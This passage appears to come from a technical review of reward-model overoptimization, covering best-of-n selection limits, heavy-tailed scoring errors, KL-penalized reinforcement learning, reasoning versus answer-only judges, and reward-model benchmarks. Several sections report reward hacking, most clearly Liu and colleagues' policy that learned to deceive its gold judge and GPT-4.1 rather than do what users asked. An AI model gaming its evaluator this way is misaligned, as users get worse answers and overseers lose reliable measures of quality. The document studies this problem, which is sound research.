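| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model ranks the correct answer, the sponge, first at n = 10, but at larger n it gives wrong answers higher scores. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so the pick at n = 30,000 has the highest gold score in the table. A person who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, so the loss for that person is larger than the gold score shows.

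### What people preferred

Human evidence on large n is scarce, but Stiennon and colleagues collected some using best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidate summaries. They ranked candidates with their reward models and also with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models. A better proxy therefore justifies ranking more candidates and produces a larger gain. The collapse under heavy optimization mentioned in the opening section came from reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-2,048 does.

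Nakano and colleagues used much smaller values of n for their web-browsing models.

| Language model | Candidates | Relative cost of writing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | about 70 |
| 175 billion | 64 | about 3,700 |

The compute figures are rough estimates that multiply the number of parameters by the number of candidates. Nakano and colleagues chose these pairings to get the most quality from a given amount of computing, not to avoid overoptimization. A developer can use that computing to sample more answers or run a larger model, and Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling was usually worthwhile but a lot was not. The values 4, 16 and 64 are therefore weak evidence of where quality would have started to fall.

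People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. To compare many settings cheaply, Nakano and colleagues trained a second 175-billion-parameter reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the selected answers. Its predictions matched human preferences well for best-of-n. This check can be repeated at every n, but two reward models trained on the same labelers' choices may share mistakes.

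### A limit set by the data

Gao's law takes the proxy as given. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much quality a given number of human comparisons can support, however the developer uses them. They proved that the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The share p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

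The proof uses the smaller of two limits, the first of which comes from the divergence. A chooser who knows nothing about quality gains nothing on average, and K limits how far an informed chooser's behavior can differ from that. When quality is normally distributed, a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why quality initially rises with the square root of KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had observed.

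The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even a perfect ranking of the answers in the data gains no more than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

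If M = 64,000 and p = 0.05 (an invented value), the data limit is 4.19σ. Doubling the comparisons raises it by 4%, to 4.35σ.

The theory is much less useful for choosing n directly. In this example, up to 6,400 relevant answers could appear in the data, so the upper limit allows thousands of candidates. But to show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons to rank one set of about 358 answers, only about 18 of which are relevant to a typical prompt. The useful n could be anywhere between these extremes, and a developer cannot readily measure p.

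### Testing the limit with a gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory in the gold-model experiment described earlier. For each amount of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew about as fast as √(log M), as the theory predicts.

The fit was close, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). Lines based on M or √M fit far worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M without it fits almost as well. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better (under best-of-n, its R² was 0.954, against 0.951 with the square root). The larger proxies favored the square root when the labels had no noise. Each fit uses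 only ten trained models, so it is unsurprising that the two are hard to tell apart.

The main trend also held where the data did not fit the theory's assumptions. The proof assumes that quality is normally distributed, but for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

Both formulas imply that doubling the data again adds little. Under the square-root formula, going from 64,000 comparisons to 128,000 yields a tenth of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000. Gaining that much again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. Doubling the data is therefore a weak reason to raise n very much.

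### What an extreme score means

In Aouad's theory, quality levels off rather than falls when the data run out, because the ideal proxy gives every unfamiliar answer an average score. Real reward models can give unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the pattern of those errors determines how quality changes as n grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) works out the possible outcomes.

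The analysis starts from Q(u), the average true quality of answers at score position u. The winner's position has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected quality of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by that density, which shifts toward u = 1 as n grows. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. The effect of adding a 65th candidate depends mostly on the slope of Q near the 98th or 99th percentile, a region that contributes almost nothing to average accuracy.

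Whether Q starts to fall depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the score is the quality plus a random error. A high score could come from a good answer or from a bad answer with a larger error. For three error distributions, each with a scale of 1, the table gives the chance that a high-scoring answer is good.

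| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With normal errors, an error of 8 is so much rarer than an error of 7 that a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a good answer. Quality keeps rising with n, but more and more slowly. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, so beyond a certain score, a higher score no longer indicates a better answer, and quality levels off. Student-t errors have heavy tails, so very large errors are not much rarer than fairly large ones. An extreme score then mostly reflects a large error, and quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer. For the Student-t errors in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11.

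A higher correlation between score and quality delays the fall under heavy tails but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with even heavier tails, the best n rose only from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95.

These results assume that errors have the same distribution for good and bad answers. If bad answers have more variable scores, quality can fall below that of a random pick even when errors are normally distributed, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad answers. In one such simulation, quality fell after n = 32 even though the proxy ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. This pattern seems plausible for reward models, since there are many ways to write a bad answer and some may look excellent.

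### Errors too rare to see

Testing best-of-n at small n can't rule out a drop in quality at large n. Suppose the reward model is wrong only about the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers. Best-of-64 picks one of those answers 0.6% of the time, while best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time. In general, a problem limited to the top-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

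Gui and colleagues prove that, whatever quality curve is measured up to some number of candidates, quality can still fall back to the level of random choice with more candidates. Extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number tested is therefore unsafe, however smooth the curve looks. Extrapolating Gao's curve from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates did work, but that curve was an average over prompts for particular proxies and a gold judge. Its success doesn't rule out a rare failure in a different reward model.

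### How often real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task, from math to following instructions, using correctness checks as the reference. Each prompt had 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

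| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Correct answers lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of the six reward models did best at n = 1, so any selection made the programs worse. These models rank code badly, which a test of pairwise accuracy would have shown. Low pairwise accuracy predicted which reward models needed a smaller n about as well as the new tail measure did. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in program quality as n increased.

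The wrong programs with the highest scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often had valid syntax and more often included a description of what the function does. When Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, the ones Eurus-7B scored highest were correct more often than average, but when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the highest-scoring ones were correct less often than average. An n that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

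A further experiment went up to n = 256 on two sets of math problems, with four reward models and two input formats. Only one of the 16 combinations showed a clear decline. A Tulu 3 reward model, given the answer without the question, peaked at n = 4 and had lost 6 points by n = 256. When Gui and colleagues put a placeholder in place of the question, the clear decline disappeared, so the unfamiliar input layout may have hurt performance more than the missing question did.

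On this evidence, many current reward models can rank dozens or even hundreds of math answers without a clear fall in quality. But the grade-school math result of Yu and colleagues, described earlier, included a drop of nearly 8 points by n = 512. Checking correctness also can't detect a loss in tone, clarity or other qualities people care about.

### When the highest score is the right choice

Best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest score. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, this rule is close to the best possible. When the data and the divergence budget are both very large, picking the top-ranked answer from a random subset achieves at least about 70% of the upper limit for any method using the same comparisons. The result assumes normally distributed quality and a proxy that makes ideal use of its data. Under different assumptions, Gui and colleagues show that adding candidates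 never lowers expected quality if the proxy's errors are independent of quality and have tails no heavier than those of Laplace errors.

When these conditions fail, one remedy is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the top score. It picks an answer at random but favors high-scoring ones, with a setting that controls how strongly. Gui and colleagues compared it with a plain limit on n, choosing both settings on half the prompts and testing them on the other half. They lowered the limit only where the top-scoring answers had been worse than average on the first half.

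| Change from best-of-32, in points of correctness | All 65 combinations | The six bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on n | +0.9 | +9.2 |
| Soft best-of-n | +0.7 | +9.2 |

The two remedies did about equally well. Limiting n is simpler and saves the compute needed for extra answers, so it is the natural first choice.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods lower an answer's score when that score is uncertain. The simplest version uses several reward models and ranks each answer by its lowest score. Suppose three reward models give a flawed answer 3.0, 0.4 and 0.9, and a sound one 1.5, 1.2 and 1.4. The flawed answer has the higher average, 1.43 against 1.37, but the sound one has the higher minimum and ranks first. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studied this approach, which relies on the reward models making different mistakes. If all three learned from the same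 labelers to overrate long answers, even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high.

Yu and colleagues use one reward model and a second network trained on typical answers. When the second network predicts badly on an answer, that answer is probably unusual, so they lower its score. This works if the reward model makes most of its large errors on unusual answers, but it also lowers the scores of unusually good answers.

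InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the highest-score rule with one designed so that quality doesn't decline as candidates are added. Its guarantee depends on coverage, meaning that the language model must produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2026, estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and favors high scores less strongly when the tail looks heavy. It needs no new labels, but it assumes that the scores alone are enough to show when high scores are unreliable.

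Gui and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. The same set of scores can arise whether the highest ones belong to good answers or bad ones. When they used the spread of the top scores to predict which reward models needed a smaller n, their predictions were worse than guessing. Their measure was cruder than the one in Best-of-Tails, and they lacked the data to test either Best-of-Tails or InferenceTimePessimism directly, so the question remains open. For now, a developer who can collect some labels should use them to check the top-scoring answers.

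### A rule for setting n

If no measurements are available, 16 candidates is a reasonable starting point. Under the bell-curve formula, best-of-16 gives about three quarters of the gain of best-of-64 with a quarter as many candidates. An error that affects one answer in 1,000 would reach the user less than 2% of the time.

To go higher, a team can take several hundred prompts like those the system will face and sample 64 answers to each from the deployed language model. After scoring them all with the reward model, the team records the top-scoring answer among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare the winner at 16 with the winner at 4, and the winner at 64 with the winner at 16, without knowing which is which. They can skip the roughly one quarter of cases where both sets have the same winner. The team should raise n only while people clearly prefer the winner from the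 larger set, and never beyond the largest n tested. If quality has a single peak, as in Gao's law, it is right to stop at the first step that brings no improvement.

Detecting a small gain takes many comparisons. With 500, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% for the larger n would be barely detectable. If the result is unclear, the smaller n is the better choice, because quality changes little near its peak and the extra answers cost money.

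This is easier with a correctness check, because it can label every answer. Given K answers to a prompt, the answer with the j-th lowest score will be the highest-scoring one in a random draw of n with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's quality by this probability and adding the results gives the expected quality for every n up to K from a single set of answers. The egg table at the start of this section uses the same weights.

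Developers should run the test separately for each important type of task, since an average over math and code could hide a reward model that fails only on code. They should also repeat it whenever the language model or the reward model changes.

The clearest sign that n is too large is that the reward score keeps rising but people no longer prefer the winning answers, or a reward model trained on separate comparisons no longer scores them higher. Another sign is that the top 1% of answers by score are worse than those just below them. Developers should also check winners that grow steadily longer, or that share a format or stock phrase across unrelated prompts, because best-of-n may be selecting for a trait that the reward model scores too highly. In any of these cases, developers should go back to the last n at which people still preferred the result.

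## Using the model's rankings to train another model

In best-of-n, the language model never changes, so the reward model keeps ranking the kind of answers it learned from. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy writes the next answers, and after thousands of updates they may look little like the answers people originally compared.

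Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can't match human preferences on all answers, so it fits them best on the answers in its training data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, the best fit for those answers is generally not the best for the answers the policy writes later.

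Developers usually limit the drift with a penalty. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward for answer y to prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. An answer loses reward if the policy is much more likely to write it than the starting model was, and β sets the size of this penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the starting model.

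### When the penalty is too weak

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with different values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse. The reward model kept predicting gains during the decline, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

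One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250. Best-of-2,048 reaches 6.63, and best-of-n would need about 10^109 candidates to reach 250, so no test of selection has come close. However, the same divergence may not do the same damage under both methods, because training and selection change the answers in different ways.

With a suitable penalty, training on the same kind of reward model worked well. People preferred the summaries of a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 points.

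### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, however small its lead. A reward model that puts every pair in the right order is therefore always optimal for best-of-n, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves. In training, the size of the lead matters too. Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the policy barely changes if the scores are nearly equal.

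The egg question illustrates this. Suppose the policy writes each of the four answers 25% of the time, and the cooks' ratings are still 0.9 for A, 0.7 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for D. One reward model has the order right but gives almost equal scores of 0.53 for A, 0.51 for C, 0.49 for B and 0.47 for D. Another wrongly puts C first and gives widely spaced scores of 0.9 for C, 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for D. In each round of a simplified training method, we multiply every answer's probability by e^score and rescale the results to add up to 1.

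| Rounds of training | Average rating, right order but close scores | Average rating, C first but spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

If the reward models were used to choose among all four answers, the first would select A and the second would select C. In training, the second produces the better policy if the developer stops before round 34, and the first does if training runs longer. The second model's policy peaks around round 6 and then gets worse as it gives C more often and A less often, while the first model's policy slowly approaches the best answer.

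Multiplying the first model's scores by a constant would speed up training. Some training methods, such as GRPO, rescale the scores for each prompt, which should weaken the effect. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so differences in scale alone don't explain their experimental results.

Their theory centers on reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers the policy is likely to write. In the example, it is 0.0005 for the first reward model and 0.125 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also show that a reward model that puts almost every pair of answers in the wrong order can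 train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer far above the rest and the policy already writes that answer fairly often.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models, using a separate reward model to provide the gold scores. Some reward models were trained on the policy's own answers and others on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

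| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than the gold scores. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off earlier and could reverse.

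After one pass, reward variance correlated with the policy's improvement at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with improvement, at −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on stored ones. But there were only six reward models, and one was perfectly accurate and slow by design, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, at 0.94. The table also shows a risk in relying on a public benchmark, because the second reward model is 13 points better than the first on stored answers but 7 points worse on the answers that training would use.

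The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce a matching rise in the gold score.

Wen and colleagues also used their ten reward models for training. The correlation between accuracy and recovery was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. The gap was wider on math prompts alone, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with PPO results. They suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO because they all change the same policy.

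The most informative test pairs for best-of-n matched a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO matched a very good answer with a middling one, probably because a policy trained with PPO soon stops writing poor answers.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* made a larger comparison, testing 13 reward models on each of four small language models, and found an even weaker link. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that some mistakes help training. Suppose a policy often writes answer C, which is decent, and rarely writes A, which is better. Correct scores reward C, so the policy may settle on C and take a very long time to learn to write A. A reward model that wrongly gives C a low score steers the policy away from C and toward A. In best-of-n, the same mistake would lower quality whenever A was missing from the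 candidates.

A reward model's accuracy can be a good guide to performance after training if the measure of accuracy accounts for the size of the scores. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the two on simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy by how close the scores were to the true ones, so a reward model that gave scores too close together would have done badly.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

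Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of generative judge, first on fixed data and then by using them to train another model. Thinking judges write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while answer-only judges give just the verdict. The judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The gold judge, which had 32 billion, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the higher-voted story in each pair counted as the better one. It then labeled roughly 21,000 other pairs to train the smaller judges.

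At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two new answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the policy favor that answer over the other.

The gold judge rated the resulting policies in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table compares each policy's highest rating during training.

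| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only training, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. The average lead was 126 points, which is equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the ratings, not how much the results would change if Raychev and colleagues repeated the training.

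By the end of training, policies trained by thinking judges had also fallen further from their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by non-thinking judges. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 training steps, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. An earlier version of one judge, which agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs, also trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

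Policies trained with larger judges were rated higher. In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size added 136 Elo points to the policy's rating with answer-only judges and 116 with thinking judges. The 136-point gain is equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons against the policy trained with the smaller judge. Doubling the size of the policy added 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with thinking judges. These figures use the average of each policy's five highest ratings.

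With answer-only judges, ratings kept rising as the judge grew larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. With thinking judges, the average fell from 1,488 at 8 billion parameters to 1,437 at 14 billion. A large judge is also more practical in training than in best-of-n, because the developer no longer needs to run it once training ends.

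All of these ratings come from a model. The gold judge matched Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked how well it judges stories written by trained policies. A policy could also get a high rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference either. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts and the thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so the training method changed along with the answer format. The follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. That judge picked the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 cases when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

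### The opposite result, and a fooled gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained with reasoning judges scored highest with the gold judge, a 120-billion-parameter model that reasons before scoring. They trained the policies with GRPO. Policies trained with answer-only judges all ended in severe overoptimization. Larger answer-only judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising.

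The judges' scores on fixed data would not have predicted this result. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one highly rated policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the policy's creative writing above a much stronger model's about 90% of the time on a public benchmark. A second automatic judge may therefore miss the same problem.

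The two studies may disagree because their gold judges differed. Answer-only judges did best in Raychev's study, where the gold judge gave only verdicts, whereas reasoning judges did best in Liu's, where the gold judge reasoned. Liu's reasoning judges did best only if they had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Without that training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement was less than a point lower, but its policies overoptimized like the others. In both studies, the most successful judges may have been those that shared the gold judge's habits, including its oversights. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but didn't test it. Neither study shows which kind of judge would train the policy that people prefer.

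### Keeping the reward model up to date

The most direct remedy for drift is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated four rounds of this with a gold model in place of labelers. Overoptimization shrank but never disappeared, and for most methods gains were small after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

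Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is still likely to write. In their summarization experiment, a gold model scored a standard PPO policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three rounds of reweighted training raised this to 73.6%. Much of the gain may have come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. In a single-run comparison, that change alone gave about two thirds of the improvement.

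Drift doesn't always ruin a reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on questions with known answers, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Progress was limited instead by the groups of eight answers used for training. In 57% of them, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the reward model's scores provided almost no useful training signal.

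### What a test of selection can tell a developer

A best-of-n test on the starting model's answers shows whether the reward model can recognize better answers at the start of training. If it ranks answers to one type of task badly, as several reward models did with short Python programs, training on that type of task will probably start in the wrong direction. The test helps reject weak reward models, but it isn't reliable for choosing between two with similar results.

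The test also can't show how fast the policy will learn, because best-of-n ignores the distance between scores. The developer can measure that distance without new labels by sampling several answers to each prompt from the model that will be trained, putting the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and comparing how widely each model's scores vary. A wide spread is useful only if the scores also rank the answers reasonably accurately.

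Testing how well the reward model selects answers also can't show when it will stop being reliable, because the answers that will expose its mistakes don't exist until training produces them. The developer has to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare the copies' answers. If quality has fallen, the developer has to go back to an earlier copy, whereas with best-of-n it is enough to lower n.

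## Testing a reward model against people before relying on it

Published benchmarks help rule out weak reward models, but they can't show how well one will replace people on a particular product, because the benchmarks' answers come from other language models and their labels often come from machines. A developer has to run a test with people to find that out.

### What three benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* gives a reward model four answers to each of nearly 1,900 prompts. In five of its six groups of prompts, exactly one answer is right, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth group has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly favoring one right answer over another. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished queries from real users, so reward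 models are unlikely to have trained on them.

The 0.87 correlation with best-of-n performance mentioned earlier comes from having reward models choose among 16 answers written by one 8-billion-parameter language model, on seven sets of tasks. Programs graded the picks for most of these tasks and a language model graded the rest, so no people judged them. A reward model with a high overall score can also be weak in one area. The highest-scoring model in the paper averaged 77.2% but scored only 55.3% on following precise instructions.

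Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the PPE benchmark in two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on, and a reward model's score is the share of votes it predicts correctly. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program checks whether each answer is correct. The reward model picks an answer from larger and larger subsets of the 32, which shows whether its picks get worse when it has more answers to choose from.

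Frick and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict what people like. Nine reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on each reward model's picks. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models without knowing which was which. For four of the nine reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, users rated the trained model no higher than the original Llama. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family did clearly better than the 20-billion version.

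PPE scores correlated with the users' ratings at 0.77, and the best predictor was plain accuracy on the human votes. Scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But the 0.77 figure is based on only nine reward models, so a 95% interval around it runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also identified the best predictor after comparing many, and several of the researchers had helped build the two reward models that ranked highest.

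*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 3,197 prompts in 49 scenarios, from translation to requests about violent crime. GPT-4's ratings determine which answer counts as better. In the best-of-n part, a reward model passes only if it scores the winning answer above all of the losing answers, of which there are at least two. Reward models scored on average 17.5% lower on this part than when comparing pairs of answers.

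To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers to prompts from other automatic benchmarks. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models matched these results better than the first RewardBench's ranking did, and its best-of-n scores usually predicted the results better than its pair scores did. Its main weakness is that the labels come from GPT-4. In a sample of pairs, people agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of those about helpfulness and 78% of those about harmlessness. A reward model that copied GPT-4 exactly would therefore get a perfect score and still disagree with people on roughly one pair in four.

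### Finding the best of four

These benchmarks mostly assume that one answer is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models favor the answer that fits what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote a new version of the prompt to suit each answer. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

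| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | |

The best of the 24 models picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time. Most of the drop from 70% on pairs comes from the larger number of wrong answers, not from an additional weakness in the model. To pick the right answer, a model has to score it above three others. If those comparisons were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would get all three right 34% of the time. But they all involve the right answer's score, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right too. If scores are normally distributed, 70% on pairs implies about 47% on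 sets of four, close to the observed 49%.

The two top models were equally accurate, but Qwen3, the prompted one, was much less stable. When Zhou and Li reworded a request without changing its meaning, the Skywork model usually kept the four answers in the same order, while Qwen3 usually changed it. A user who rephrased a question could therefore get a different answer.

Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and the researchers inspected only a fifth of the set by hand. The 49% therefore doesn't measure how often reward models pick the answer people would pick.

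### How the gap varies between tasks

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared people with nine reward models on generated video. They made a version of each clip with one specific flaw and asked which of the two was better, so they knew the right answer without taking a vote. Reward models judged 1,000 pairs for each of eight flaws, and people judged 45.

| Flaw in the worse clip | People | Best reward model |
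|---|---|---|
| Segments in the wrong order | 100% | 60.8% |
| Stuttering motion | 93% | 71.6% |
| Motion regenerated between frames | 100% | 84.7% |
| One detail of the prompt missing or wrong | 98% | 78.9% |
| Lower visual quality from fewer processing steps | 84% | 80.5% |
| Weaker generator, same opening frame | 98% | 76.3% |
| Weaker generator, 5B | 98% | 89.6% |
| Weakest generator, 1.3B | 100% | 81.6% |

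People scored higher on every flaw, by 3.5 to 39 points. The smallest lead could be due to chance, because with 45 pairs the standard error of the human score is about 5 points. The table also understates the gap a developer would face, because it shows only the best score among nine reward models for each flaw. Five different models came first on at least one flaw, but a developer normally has to choose a single model for everything.

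Scores on five published benchmarks did not reliably predict the failure on clips in the wrong order. Rank correlations between benchmark scores and accuracy on this flaw ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was statistically significant. Similar average scores can also hide large differences. Two reward models with averages of 69.7% and 68.4% were 14 points apart on regenerated motion.

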